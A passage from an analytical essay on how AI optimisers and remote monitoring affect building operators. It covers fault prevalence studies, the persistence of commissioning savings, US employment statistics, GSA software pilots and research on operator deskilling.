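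The interviews therefore give more support to the claim that buildings need more skilled operators than to the essay's picture of operators who already know their buildings thoroughly. But lack of skill is only part of the problem. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that operators had the technical means to save energy but were held back by low status, poor feedback about room conditions and a lack of energy data. Abuimara, Hobson and colleagues interviewed 30 North American professionals for *Current state and future challenges in building management* (2021) and also found organisational and technological barriers, as well as gaps in knowledge. An owner who pays for a course but gives the operator no energy data and no time to study it will probably see little benefit.

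### Giving the software the context

Most of the context in the essay's examples could reach an AI system as data. The event is in a booking calendar, the owner can enter the sensitive tenant's requirements once, and the BAS can require a typed reason for every override. Software would probably handle the recurring alarm better than a person, since it can easily count repairs in a maintenance log and runs continuously. The misplaced damper is harder to find, because that takes a position sensor, a test that moves the damper and measures the airflow, or a person to inspect it.

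The German interviews help explain why buildings rarely have such data. Occupants give most of their feedback orally, and nobody stores it. Few buildings could detect centrally which rooms were in use, and one respondent had turned off presence control of the lighting after too many complaints. The control responded to movement, so the lights could go out while people sat still at their desks. Data-protection rules and the worries of occupants and owners often kept operators from using the data they had. More data would not always have helped. One operator said that even if he knew everyone's preferred temperature, he could adjust only the temperature of the water supplied to the whole heating system.

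Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. Language models can read complaints and repair notes that older software couldn't use, and the office trial described earlier already took occupants' feedback into account. Siemens says its autonomous buildings will learn patterns of behaviour and anticipate what people need. But a pattern learned from ordinary weeks gives little warning of a one-off event. Complaints also come mainly from people who are very dissatisfied or unusually sensitive, as Hahn and colleagues point out, so complaints alone would give a distorted picture, whether software or an operator relies on them.

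Written records would help people too. The Danish respondents had been in their jobs for between three months and 36 years, and somebody three months into the job knows little of a building's history beyond what others have told them or written down. If only one operator knows that history, the owner loses it when that operator leaves. This is a reason to value experienced operators and also to have them write down what they know, although doing so makes them easier to replace.

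Much of this context doesn't require engineering skill, either. A receptionist may know about the event before the operator does. When saving energy conflicts with a tenant's comfort, the owner can decide in advance which takes priority and set operating limits within which an automatic system may act without approval. But the software can't get information from a database if nobody thought to record it, and a skilled person walking through the plant room is more likely than a receptionist to notice what was left out.

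### When fallback control takes over

Bainbridge's argument applies least well to buildings in assuming that a person must take control when the automation fails. In a building, fallback control, such as the BAS's ordinary schedules and setpoints, can take over instead. Bainbridge allowed for something similar, since she recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap and held that some failures happen too fast for people to handle. With fallback control, nobody has to hold the supply air at 13 °C by moving a valve by hand, so losing fine manual skill matters much less in a building than in an aircraft.

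Supervision is also easier, because buildings change slowly. An operator who can't examine every setpoint change can still compare room temperatures, complaints and energy use with what the building should achieve. This check could miss some faults. The leaking heating valve, for example, leaves the rooms comfortable and affects only energy use, so it can be detected only if somebody knows how much energy to expect.

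However, fallback control does not diagnose or repair faults. It protects the building if the optimiser fails, but it uses the same valves and fans, and often the same sensors, so it cannot move a seized valve either. The fallback settings also need upkeep, since a schedule that has sat unused for two years may be wrong for tenants who have moved in since.

An account in the facilities-management outlet TWinFM describes a building with this kind of problem, where changing setpoints and schedules in response to complaints had never stabilised the system. An analytics platform then showed that the building was calling for heat without a valid reason. People investigated and found heating valves stuck open in the fan-coil units (small units that heat or cool individual rooms), letting hot water flow through constantly. They repaired the valves, changed the control strategy, and flushed and rebalanced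 parts of the heating circuit. This is a single case told by someone who was involved, but an optimiser that could change only setpoints might have gone on changing them without fixing the valves.

Software is also getting better at diagnosis, as the experiments with language models and air-handling faults showed. If it handles the common faults, people will be left with the rare and confusing ones, as Bainbridge would have predicted. A well-run building may not have enough of these to keep its operator in practice. The owner could pay for regular training, as she proposed, or call in a specialist who traces such faults every week in other buildings. The specialist would be in better practice but wouldn't know that the same repair had already failed six times unless somebody had written it down.

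## The case that operating work changes hands, and the jobs that remain

Some people expect the work of running a building to remain, but think automation will mostly lead owners to split it among several people, many of whom work elsewhere and for other employers. An owner who calls in a specialist for rare faults has already begun to do this. This view is compatible with much of the other two, because the resident operator may well go and the building may still depend on skilled people.

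### One fault, several people

The University of Toronto monitors campus buildings from a remote operations centre. In its article *F&S launches Remote Operations and Control Centre to help manage climate control*, maintenance manager John Walker recalls the centre's analysts noticing that an air-handling unit was drawing in too much hot outdoor air. Building engineers and control technicians then found the cause on site and corrected it. A resident operator might have done all of this alone, but might also have missed the fault, since extra cooling can hide it from the people in the rooms.

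The table below divides the work among six roles. Titles vary between employers, and in a small building one person may fill several roles.

| Role | Main tasks | Skills | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site technician | Rounds, repairs, resets, visits to occupants | Mechanical and electrical work, safe use of tools | One building, or a round of several |
| Remote operations analyst | Watching alarms and trends, changing setpoints and schedules, deciding whom to send | Reading data, knowing how plant behaves | A control centre |
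| Controls engineer | Writing and correcting sequences, tuning loops, connecting the optimiser to the BAS | Programming, control methods, networks | An office, with site visits |
| Commissioning specialist | Testing whether systems work as intended, at handover and later | Measurement, planning tests, reading designs | On site for the length of a project |
| Facility manager | Setting priorities, budgets and standards, hiring staff and contractors | Management, enough engineering to question advice | An office, often for several buildings |
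| Contractor or vendor staff | Servicing chillers and boilers, maintaining software | Detailed knowledge of one trade or product | Wherever the next call is, or a vendor's office |

Some of these people do in advance what an operator used to do on the spot. Suppose classrooms may reach 26 °C on a very hot afternoon but a laboratory in the same building may not. An operator in the plant room could know this and favour the laboratory, but an optimiser has to be given it as an operating limit. The facility manager decides the priority, the controls engineer programs it, and the commissioning specialist tests that it works on a hot day. If the laboratory moves to another floor, somebody has to tell all three.

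### Remote operations centres

Monitoring the plant is the easiest part of the job to move, because the BAS already turns most of it into data. BOMA's *A Case Study in High Tech Customer Service*, from a US association of building owners and managers, describes a centre near Arlington, Virginia, where the property company JBG SMITH controls the automation systems of more than 80 buildings. Engineers work there day and night and can restart failed heating and cooling equipment from their desks.

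Universities run similar services. The controls staff in the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Building Automation Systems* adjust room temperatures within minutes without sending a technician. They also change operating hours to suit the season, the teaching timetable and special events.

Other centres belong to outside companies. *Can big data help building owners slash op ex budgets*, in Building Design+Construction, describes an early one at JLL (then Jones Lang LaSalle), a large property services company. Procter & Gamble tried the service in 12 buildings totalling 3.2 million square feet. Equipment makers sell monitoring too. Johnson Controls, in *Remote Monitoring Management*, offers staff who watch fire, refrigeration and electrical systems as well as heating and cooling, while Carrier's *BluEdge Command Center* includes remote commissioning. All these accounts are by or about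 organisations with a service to promote, so they are weaker evidence of the centres' performance than of the services they offer.

People who monitor buildings remotely don't all do the same job. JBG SMITH's engineers know building systems well and try to solve problems themselves. Kelso Building Services' advertisement for a *Facilities Monitoring Technician* describes a job closer to dispatching. The technician checks a job's scope, priority and authorisation before sending anyone, follows its progress and writes reports for the customer. The company's training covers the fundamentals of heating, cooling and building automation, which suggests that a recruit may not know them yet. An owner buying "remote monitoring" should find out which kind of worker will be watching the alarms.

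It is hard to say how many buildings one person can look after. JBG SMITH's 80 buildings are shared by a whole centre working in shifts. The Canadian interviewees gave totals as high as 160, but nobody personally runs the plant in 160 buildings. The number of buildings is also a poor measure of workload, because a hospital and a small school each count as one. A more useful measure would be the number of faults per week that need a person's judgement, divided by the number of people available to judge them.

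### What can fall between the roles

The leaking heating valve from the previous section could go undiagnosed if four people each saw only part of the evidence. An analyst sees that the chilled-water valve is open wider than last month and asks for a check. The on-site technician finds the rooms comfortable and closes the job. A controls engineer, looking into slow cooling on hot afternoons, lowers the water temperature. The facility manager sees a high gas bill and blames the weather. Each acts reasonably on what they know, but someone with all four pieces of information would probably have felt the pipe to check whether the heating valve was leaking.

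This example is invented, but the fan-coil building described earlier had much the same problem, and the pipeline operators in the Michigan accident also lacked information from the site.

Contracts can widen such gaps. Checking authorisation before each visit sensibly controls costs, but it works best for faults somebody can already name. An operator who thinks a pump sounds odd walks over and listens, whereas a contractor needs a work order, and few customers will pay for a visit because something might be wrong. A software vendor paid from energy savings also has little reason to look for faults its software can't fix.

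*Facility Manager Needs*, a January 2026 article on AutomatedBuildings, says that fault detection is valuable only if someone is watching for faults and acting on them. It treats both as the job of a single facility team. If one company watches and another acts, the owner also has to make sure that they talk to each other and that one of them stays responsible for each fault until it is fixed.

Dividing the work also has advantages. An analyst who sees 80 buildings can notice that one air-handling unit uses twice as much chilled water as similar units elsewhere, which a resident operator cannot know. The interviews in the previous section also suggest that many operators never had complete information about their buildings. At Toronto, the analysts pass their data to the people who go to the unit, who then start with more information than a complaint would have given them. The loss is greatest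 where a good resident operator leaves and nobody takes over the job of putting that information together.

### The employment figures

If automation were removing operators or moving their work to others, official statistics might show it. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for stationary engineers with those in its *General Maintenance and Repair Workers* and *Administrative Services and Facilities Managers*.

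| US occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Openings a year | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engineers and boiler operators | 31,200 | +1,000 (3%) | 3,200 | $78,620 |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 1,621,800 | +68,600 (4%) | 148,700 | $49,590 |
| Facilities managers | 165,900 | +7,600 (5%) | 36,100, including administrative services managers | $106,660 |

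On the contractors' side, HR Dive reports that the Bureau projects 8 per cent growth to 2034 for heating, air-conditioning and refrigeration mechanics, with about 40,100 openings a year. The Bureau therefore expects none of these occupations to shrink, and it expects the mechanics, who travel from site to site, to grow fastest. This fits only loosely with the idea that operating work changes hands. The Bureau expects steady demand for stationary engineers because it expects large facilities to keep using steam and plant to keep needing routine maintenance, so its projection does not test what AI can do.

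Growth accounts for only about 100 of the 3,200 annual openings for stationary engineers. Nearly all the rest come from people who retire or change occupation. The total doesn't measure how many vacancies employers can't fill.

Past employment figures are less reassuring than the projection. Employers reported 52,510 stationary engineers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 33,840 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, a fall of 36 per cent. Ordinary automation, the closure of steam plants and factories, or a change of job title may each have caused part of the fall.

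The job counts appear to depend heavily on job titles. Hotels and other lodging employed 5,470 stationary engineers in 2023 but only about 1,900, or 6 per cent of the occupation's total, in 2025. Many of the others are probably now counted under another occupation, since hotels are unlikely to have dismissed two-thirds of these workers in two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of households also differs sharply from its survey of employers. In *Employed people by detailed occupation and age*, households reported 108,000 stationary engineers in 2025, more than three times the employers' figure, but only 717,000 general maintenance workers, less than half the employers' figure. Some people probably describe themselves as building engineers while their employers list them as maintenance workers.

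The household figures also don't confirm the long decline. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has 115,000 full-time stationary engineers in 2000, 45,000 in 2020 and 116,000 in 2025. The occupation can't have more than doubled in five years, and the last figure is larger than the 108,000 workers of all kinds in the age table, so the sample is evidently too small to measure such a trend. The employers' survey is the better guide. It supports a substantial decline in the job title, but it doesn't show whether the work disappeared or somebody else now does it.

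### JLL's staffing and its survey

JLL uses AI to run buildings for many owners. Its Real Estate Management Services division has more than 88,000 people and looks after nearly six billion square feet. In *The humanist at the top of real estate's automation machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the division's head, Neil Murray, says he firmly believes automation won't shrink it. When Fortune asked whether headcount had grown over the past three years, JLL declined to give figures ahead of its earnings, but called headcount "stable" and expected it to stay flat or grow modestly in 2027.

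A JLL spokesperson added that holding headcount flat while increasing output was "a meaningful result". If that output includes more floor space, each building gets fewer people even though nobody loses a job. The headcount also covers many kinds of work across a large organisation, so it could stay level while the number of operators falls and the number of analysts rises. The statement is evidence against mass dismissals so far, but it provides little evidence about operators.

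*AI redesigns jobs, not cuts them* (Olp, 2026) reports another JLL finding, that 60 per cent of business leaders expected their workforces to grow and 40 per cent expected them to shrink. The respondents were more than 2,200 senior executives and corporate real estate leaders in 21 countries and 15 industries. They were describing their own companies' workforces, which might consist of bank staff or factory workers, so the figures are not a forecast for the people who run their buildings. The two shares also add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for respondents who expected no change.

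*The future of work survey 2026* (Pradere, Naït-Belkacem and Ruiz de Castañeda, 2026) found that skills gaps had overtaken budgets as the main barrier for real estate departments, for the first time in 15 years of the research. The missing skills were mainly in AI, analytics and new technology, so the finding doesn't show a shortage of people who can repair a chiller. Pradere and colleagues advise companies to keep strategic control and use outside partners where they lack expertise. JLL sells such services and so stands to gain from this advice, but if companies follow it, more of the work will move to contractors and vendors.

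### Promotion for whom?

An optimistic version of this view holds that automation will free people for better work. *Rethinking FM*, published in the International Facility Management Association's magazine, FMJ, predicts that facility managers will move from daily operations to strategic oversight, technology, sustainability and cybersecurity. It says their future is "no longer about managing HVAC systems or responding to tenant complaints".

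That forecast may be fair for facility managers, who are already managers, but operators would first have to get such posts, and there aren't many. If facilities managers' share of openings matches their share of jobs in the combined category, about 13,500 of these posts come up each year. Even if all of them went to operators and maintenance workers, fewer than one in 100 of those workers would be promoted each year. Outsiders also get these posts, because the job typically requires a bachelor's degree, often in business. Experience as a maintenance worker helps, and some people enter with only a high school diploma, but most operators can't expect this promotion.

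Operators could also take on more skilled work without changing jobs, which might have raised their real pay. Stationary engineers' mean annual pay rose 65 per cent between 2002 and 2023, from $44,220 to $73,170, but consumer prices rose slightly more. These figures leave out anyone promoted into another occupation, so some individuals may have done much better.

### Where new operators would learn the work

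Even if experienced operators keep their skills, somebody eventually has to replace them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, stationary engineers usually learn on the job, starting with basic tasks such as monitoring temperatures and pressures and moving on to harder work such as repairing ruptured boiler tubes. The BAS and the remote centre take over the basic tasks, so an employer has less reason to pay a beginner but still needs someone who can do the harder work.

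General maintenance workers are in a better position because they start with jobs that optimisers don't do, such as fixing taps and replacing light bulbs. Some could move from there into plant work. Formal apprenticeships are another route, but they usually take four years, with 8,000 hours of work and 600 hours of instruction. There are so few that employers often struggle to find people who have completed one. Places that license operators usually require experience as well.

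Chris Timmins, an executive at the building software company IOTech Systems, writes in Facilities Management Advisor's *The Building Whisperers Are Retiring. What Happens to What They Know?* that the engineers who know their buildings best are overwhelmingly in their 60s and that the supply of younger replacements is "thin to nonexistent". The Bureau's age table supports a milder version of this claim. In 2025 the median age was 48.6 for stationary engineers, 43.5 for general maintenance workers and 39.9 for heating and cooling mechanics. About 36 per cent of stationary engineers were 55 or older, so most were not close to retirement, though the most experienced may have been.

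More worryingly, only about 2,000 of the 108,000 stationary engineers, or 2 per cent, were under 25. That compares with 9 per cent of general maintenance workers, 12 per cent of the mechanics and 10 per cent of water and wastewater plant operators, who also spend much of their time monitoring equipment. However, another 26,000 stationary engineers were between 25 and 34, so people do still enter the occupation, perhaps after starting in another trade. These are small numbers from a rough survey, and a single year can't show whether automation has reduced the number of beginners.

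Timmins's remedy is software that keeps a building's history, so that a new technician can look up what is normal for a unit, when it last behaved like this and what fixed it. That would help, though his company has an interest in selling it. But he also describes a veteran who could hear from the corridor that something was wrong. The veteran's successor had the same certificates, tools and documents but couldn't do it. Timmins expects the software to let the same team manage more buildings, which would leave each person less time to learn each one.

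Remote centres could provide new entry-level jobs, and Kelso's monitoring technician may be an example. Such a job teaches people to read alarms and follow up repairs, but to learn hands-on work such as freeing a seized valve, they would need to spend part of their time on site with a technician. A university that employs both its analysts and its building engineers can arrange that fairly easily. It is harder when a vendor runs the centre and a contractor sends the technicians, because each would be paying to train people for the other's work. Among the companies in JLL's survey, those furthest ahead with AI were more inclined than others to invest in entry-level staff, but Pradere and colleagues found no clear trend overall.

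## Whether automated buildings keep working well when left alone

The three views of the operator's future first differ on whether a building keeps working well between visits. An owner whose well-adjusted building stays that way for years can manage with remote monitoring and an occasional technician. But if the building goes wrong within months, someone competent has to keep correcting it, either on site or remotely.

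Most large commercial buildings already have a building automation system, but the controls "often aren't properly programmed and are allowed to deteriorate over time", says Srinivas Katipamula, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in the US Department of Energy's *Report Delves Into the Impacts of Commercial Building Controls on Energy Savings* (2017).

### How a building drifts

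Drift has several causes. A temperature sensor ages and starts reading a degree low. A damper's motor fails, or its linkage sticks. A classroom becomes a computer laboratory, but its schedule and airflow stay the same. Someone enters an override to deal with a temporary problem and forgets to release it.

Other faults are present from the start. Jachman (2023), in *Advanced Building Automation*, describes a chiller at a Californian university that had been short cycling (switching on and off too often) since its installation in 2016. Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software eventually detected the problem in stored data. After the repair, the chiller's electricity demand fell from close to 20 kW to under 15 kW.

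A forgotten override can waste more than that. Suppose a 15 kW supply fan should run for 12 hours on each of five weekdays, or 60 hours a week. One evening an operator overrides it to stay on for a late event, and nobody releases the override. The fan now runs for all 168 hours of the week:

wasted energy = 15 kW × (168 − 60) hours = 1,620 kWh a week

At 11 cents per kWh, this costs about $178 a week, or more than $9,000 a year. The cost could be higher because the fan also brings in outdoor air that the plant has to heat or cool, or lower if the fan slows down at night. Occupants are unlikely to complain, since the building is comfortable whenever they are in it. Either an override that expired automatically or an operator who remembered to cancel it would have prevented the waste.

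### Faults that leave the room at 21 °C

Feedback control can hide a fault from anyone who looks only at temperatures, as with the leaking heating valve described earlier. Suppose people and computers give off 2 kW of heat in a meeting room, and the BAS holds the room at 21 °C by supplying cool air. The valve on the room's radiator then sticks partly open, which adds another 3 kW. For the temperature to stay constant, the cooling has to match all the heat coming in:

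cooling = 2 kW + 3 kW = 5 kW

The plant is now supplying 5 kW of cooling and 3 kW of heating to a room that needs only 2 kW of cooling. The room temperature will rise only if the unwanted heat exceeds the spare cooling capacity, so a larger fault can go unnoticed for longer in a building with more spare capacity.

The fault does show up in other readings, because the room's air damper is open wider than usual and the heating system is delivering heat in warm weather. An FDD rule that flags simultaneous heating and cooling in a room could detect it if the BAS has a reading from the radiator. Many radiators have only a hand-operated valve and send no reading, so someone has to touch the pipe to check whether it is hot.

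A faulty sensor can also hide a problem from the building automation system (BAS). If the room's thermometer reads 1.5 °C low and the setpoint is 21 °C, the controller will hold the room at 22.5 °C. No alarm sounds, because the only measurement available matches the setpoint. An occupant may well notice the extra warmth before the BAS detects a fault.

### How common the faults are

Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities*, analysed building automation system data from 151 buildings across the United States. Almost every building had something to improve. The most common problem appeared in 74 per cent of the buildings, and the twentieth most common still appeared in 23 per cent. Air-handling units accounted for 40 per cent of the 20 most common problems. The others concerned schedules, zone controls, and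 the distribution of chilled and hot water.

The number of problems in a building had little to do with its age or size and instead reflected how people ran it. This supports the claim that good operation matters, but it also suggests that many operators let problems build up, because most of these buildings presumably had somebody in charge of the plant at the time. The analysis doesn't compare buildings that have resident operators with similar buildings that don't, which is the comparison an owner would want.

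*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger data set, drawn from fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software. Six software companies and one large owner supplied fault reports covering 3,660 air-handling units and 53,865 terminal units. On any given day, 40 per cent of the air-handling units and 30 per cent of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. The most common fault was supply air that did not match its setpoint, which affected 55 per cent of air-handling units at some time. Cooling-coil valve faults affected 35 per cent.

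The average building had 245 reported faults a month, counting repeats of a fault on the same machine only once. Crowe and colleagues calculate that a large building with 30 air-handling units and 445 terminal units would average 535 a month. At 20 minutes each, investigating them would take one person about 178 hours, which is more than a month's work before any repairs. A list that long can easily overload the people who receive it.

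Some reported faults are false alarms, although early results from site visits suggested that the reports were generally accurate. Products also differ in how large a deviation has to be before they report it. The count treats a slightly miscalibrated sensor and a seized valve as one fault each, so the 40 per cent of units with faults were not necessarily all working badly.

These owners had all installed software to find faults, but many of the faults remained. For example, once an air-handling unit had a fault with its supply-air humidity, the software reported that fault on 43 per cent of days on average. The data can't show whether operators had judged such faults harmless, could not afford to repair them or never read the reports.

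### How long a good adjustment lasts

The best evidence on how fast buildings drift comes from follow-up studies of buildings that specialists had tuned, a process called commissioning. Claridge and Toole (2007), in *A Follow-up Study on the Persistence of Savings*, followed ten buildings at Texas A&M University that were commissioned in 1996 or early 1997. A year later, the buildings were using on average 44.8 per cent less chilled water than before commissioning. By 2000 that saving had shrunk to 35.1 per cent, and the saving in hot water had fallen from 67.3 to 49.7 per cent. Bourassa (2004), in *Evaluation of Retrocommissioning Persistence in Large Commercial Buildings*, summarises the Texas research as showing that about 80 per cent of the energy savings remained after three to four years.

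Most of the early loss came from two buildings where equipment and controls had failed. These failures wasted about $150,000 a year until engineers repaired them and repeated the commissioning in 2001. The two buildings then saved more heating and cooling than they had in 1997. Savings in the other eight buildings declined slowly, falling over an average of more than seven years from 45.0 to 36.3 per cent for chilled water and from 54.4 to 40.5 per cent for hot water.

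If other buildings behave like these, most drift slowly and a few fail badly. An owner could then watch energy use remotely and send a specialist when it jumps. However, these buildings had not been left alone. Their campus had its own maintenance staff, and Claridge and Toole had yet to establish what work had been done on each building since 2000. Many of the original energy meters had also become faulty, so some of the later figures are doubtful, and an owner who relies on meters to detect drift would need to maintain them too.

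Savings lasted less well in a programme run by ComEd, the electricity utility for northern Illinois. In *How Retrocommissioning Leads to Long-Term Energy Efficiency*, Gunasingh, Lord and Hackel checked 28 buildings three to six years after specialists had retuned them and found that 60.8 per cent of the electricity savings remained. The buildings retuned in 2010 and 2011 had kept 76.4 per cent, but the more recent group had kept only 49 per cent. Two very large buildings in that group had done badly and lowered its average, and a couple of buildings had a similarly large effect on the average in Texas.

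In Illinois, changes to filters and airflow lasted longest, while changes to lighting controls, start times for air-handling units and thermostat settings lasted least well. Start times and thermostat settings are easy to change from a screen, and Gunasingh and colleagues found that facilities staff often overwrote the energy-saving measures while dealing with complaints and urgent maintenance. Buildings kept more of their savings when an outside contractor managed the building automation system than when the owner's staff did.

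This weakens the case for a resident operator but doesn't settle the matter, because some of the overwritten settings may have been bad ones. If a later start saves electricity but leaves the lobby cold at 8:00, an operator who restores the earlier start has corrected a mistake, yet the study would still count the change as a lost saving. Staff trained on the measures also kept significantly more of the savings than untrained staff, and buildings with high staff turnover lost more. Bobker and colleagues similarly observe, from teaching operators, that operators tend to override a control sequence if they don't understand the reason for it, but adopt it eagerly once they do.

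In Britain, the PROBE studies (Post-occupancy Review of Buildings and their Engineering) examined the same problem from the designer's side. Between 1995 and 2002, a team that included Bill Bordass and Adrian Leaman revisited around 20 recently completed buildings to see how they worked in use. They repeatedly found controls and plant that were too complicated for the occupiers to manage. Equipment often ran when nobody needed it, because leaving it on was the easiest way to avoid trouble. Some complex buildings worked well, but they had capable and attentive managers. PROBE's lesson was that owners who can't hire such people should choose a simpler building. Adding an optimiser to a building that is already too complicated could make matters worse.

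### From finding faults to fixing them

Energy-management software that includes FDD saves an average of 9 per cent of energy and recovers its cost in two years, according to Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*. Traditional commissioning saves about 6 per cent. Simulations of US commercial buildings, however, put the potential saving from better control and operation at 29 per cent. Granderson and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of people to fix the problems and the time it takes to change BAS settings by hand.

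The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. According to the Department of Energy, the most valuable measures in the simulations included changing temperature setpoints and reducing minimum airflow, which would save energy even in a building with no faults. Grant Salmon, who sells building controls for Honeywell and so has little reason to understate their savings, told Jachman that he is sceptical of promises above 20 per cent. He thinks 10 to 15 per cent is most likely in the New York area, where many owners have had to audit their energy use for years.

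Owners also leave many known problems unfixed. Of the 151 buildings that Katipamula and colleagues analysed, 69 acted on some or all of the recommendations. Implementation rates were 60 per cent for schedules, 50 per cent for zone controls, a little over 40 per cent for air-handling units and hot water, and 35 per cent for chilled water. Changing a schedule takes a few minutes at a screen, while work on a chilled-water system can involve pumps and valves that serve the whole building. The median saving was 12 per cent of the building's energy, ranging from nothing to 50 per cent. In the Illinois programme, owners carried out 167 of 231 recommended measures, or 72 per cent, so support from a utility may help.

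An operator can have good reasons for leaving a fault alone. At the City College of New York, students developed a measure of how efficiently the campus pumps were running and estimated what excess pumping would cost. Bobker and colleagues report that the chief engineer, who had more urgent problems, did not adopt the measure because any excess pumping did not threaten operations. The engineer was probably right to deal with the urgent problems first, but the pumps could waste electricity for years if faults that don't threaten operations are always put off.

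### The US government's pilot in four buildings

An optimiser that changes settings by itself might avoid this delay. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US federal buildings, tried an optimiser called Nantum in two courthouse and office buildings in Texas and two federal buildings in and near Washington. *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform* (Pachuta, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes how Nantum used sensors at the entrances to count the people inside. It combined the counts with weather data to set when the fans started, and it lowered the duct pressure as people left at lunchtime and towards the end of the day.

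GSA's *EMIS with Automated System Optimization* (2022) reports that in three of the four buildings, the automatic lunchtime and evening reductions ran for more than a year without operational problems, after some initial trial and error. At the fourth, the headquarters of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the lunchtime reductions ran only intermittently and the programming problems persisted.

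The pandemic emptied the buildings during the pilot, so researchers modelled the energy savings instead of measuring them. They estimated savings of 11 per cent of the whole building's energy at the Austin courthouse and 5 per cent at the Dallas building. In Maryland, they estimated savings of 8 per cent of the energy used by the fans the software controlled. Neither Texas building would have saved enough to pay for the software. Austin would have saved $23,822 a year against a subscription of $25,100, and Dallas only $7,343 against $25,311, partly because electricity in Dallas was cheap.

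Staff liked the software's information better than its automatic control. In the discussion groups, 20 of 21 participants said they would keep the display that combined data from all the buildings, but only 10 of 21 would keep the automatic control, and the answers depended largely on people's jobs. Supporters of automatic control said it relieved pressure, since nobody can follow 30,000 data points. One critic pointed out that when only 30 people were in the building, a lunchtime reduction could be triggered at the wrong time if six of them left. Another participant would not use automatic control in a building with a laboratory, where the wrong temperature or humidity could ruin an experiment.

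Pachuta and colleagues note that building operators, in both companies and government, are often reluctant to hand control to outside software. They advise GSA to find a project leader among each site's staff and train the others. They also recommend starting with buildings that have been through commissioning in the past four years and have no major faults, because existing control problems would interfere with the optimiser. Owners therefore can't use such software as a substitute for repairs. The pilot did help with repairs, though, because its combined display revealed several problems that staff had not known about.

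GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a second, less successful trial of the same product at a federal courthouse in Las Vegas, where the software also had to reduce electricity demand at peak times. The building was already very efficient and had an engaged facilities team. Energy use fell by 4.3 per cent from its 2021 level, but temperatures drifted too far and humidity became a problem. Early on, the duct pressure was set too low, so too little air reached the rooms, people complained of mugginess, and the software had to be overridden. That fault was fixed, but calls about hot and cold rooms increased during the trial, and the operations team eventually asked for the software to be switched off.

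GSA concluded that software of this kind probably needs a person in the loop for now, and that tuning it properly could take a year. Courtrooms are a hard test because they have strict temperature requirements, and the software was deliberately letting temperatures vary to cut peak demand. An optimiser that only tried to save energy might have caused fewer complaints. But the duct pressure fault came from the optimiser's own settings, and it took people on site to recognise it.

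### What software can repair by itself

Some faults exist only in the BAS's settings, and software can correct those without anyone touching the plant. Granderson and colleagues report on corrections and control improvements of this kind in 44 buildings in the United States, Canada and Australia. In one test, the software checked 250 terminal units against the owner's written temperature policy, found 30 setpoint violations, and restored setpoints to the permitted range. In another, somebody had overridden a chilled-water valve to stay partly open although the supply air was already too warm. The software had identified the override by the next morning, an operator approved releasing it, and the air cooled.

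In a third test, the software compared a fan's running time with its intended schedule over two days and corrected the schedule if they differed by more than five hours. The same check would catch the 15 kW fan from the earlier example after two weekdays, when it had run for 24 extra hours and wasted 360 kWh. But correcting the schedule would not stop that fan unless the software also released the override.

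Granderson and colleagues recommend leaving the final decision on overrides to staff, because people often use overrides as a temporary fix. For example, if an operator has set a fan to high speed because a cooling valve is stuck, releasing that override would make the rooms hotter.

The table shows how far software can go with some common faults.

| Fault | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
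|---|---|---|
| Wrong schedule or setpoint | Restore the value in the owner's policy | Keep the policy up to date |
| Forgotten override | Find it and release it | Confirm that nobody needs it |
| Valve that keeps swinging open and shut | Test the control loop and retune it | Free the actuator, if sticking is the cause |
| Sensor that reads slightly wrong | Correct the reading, given a reliable comparison | Replace the sensor if it fails |
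| Leaking or stuck damper | Move it and check the airflow | Inspect and repair it |
| Room with a new use | Flag unusual occupancy or temperatures | Decide what the room now needs |

Granderson and colleagues estimate that five of the methods, which correct settings or continually adjust the air supply, could together save about 12 per cent of a building's energy. That is roughly two-fifths of the 29 per cent potential, and it comes from the same simulations. The field tests mostly lasted hours or days, which is too short to measure savings. The corrections also don't stop a fault from coming back. If operators keep overriding a fan because a valve sticks, the software can release the override every week, but somebody still has to repair the valve.

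Sensors, valves and dampers were most often at fault in the air-handling units that Crowe and colleagues studied. Software may correct some sensors, but a stuck valve or damper needs a visit. Most such visits can wait until a technician who covers several buildings is free, as long as somebody has noticed the fault and put it on the technician's list.

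## Whether operators lose skills when automation does the routine work

Software can find many faults, but someone still has to work out why a valve keeps sticking. Suppose three operators each fail to trace a leaking heating valve. The owner sees the same unrepaired leak each time, but the operators need different help. Asha could trace leaks ten years ago but has forgotten how because software has found every one since, so she needs practice. Ben joined after the software arrived and never learned, so he needs teaching. Carla traces leaks every week in other buildings, but she hasn't looked at this one since spring and doesn't know that a contractor has rewired the valve. She needs half an hour with the building's records.

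Most of the research is about Asha's problem, deskilling in the strict sense. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term "skill erosion", which also covers people like Ben.

### Students on a distillation column

Refineries and chemical plants use advanced process control (APC), software that sits above the ordinary control loops and continually adjusts the process, much as a supervisory optimiser does in a building. People in the industry had suspected for years that operators lost skills when APC was running. Some companies switched it off for a week at a time so operators could practise, but nobody had measured the loss. The Center for Operator Performance, which the control vendor Emerson describes as a consortium of process companies and vendors, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to measure it.

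Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquids. Once their performance was steady, he had them run it for different periods with advanced process control (APC) on or off. The Center's founder, Dave Strobhar, described the results in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10 per cent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 to about 30 per cent. Students who spent three to six weeks under APC did no worse than those who spent two.

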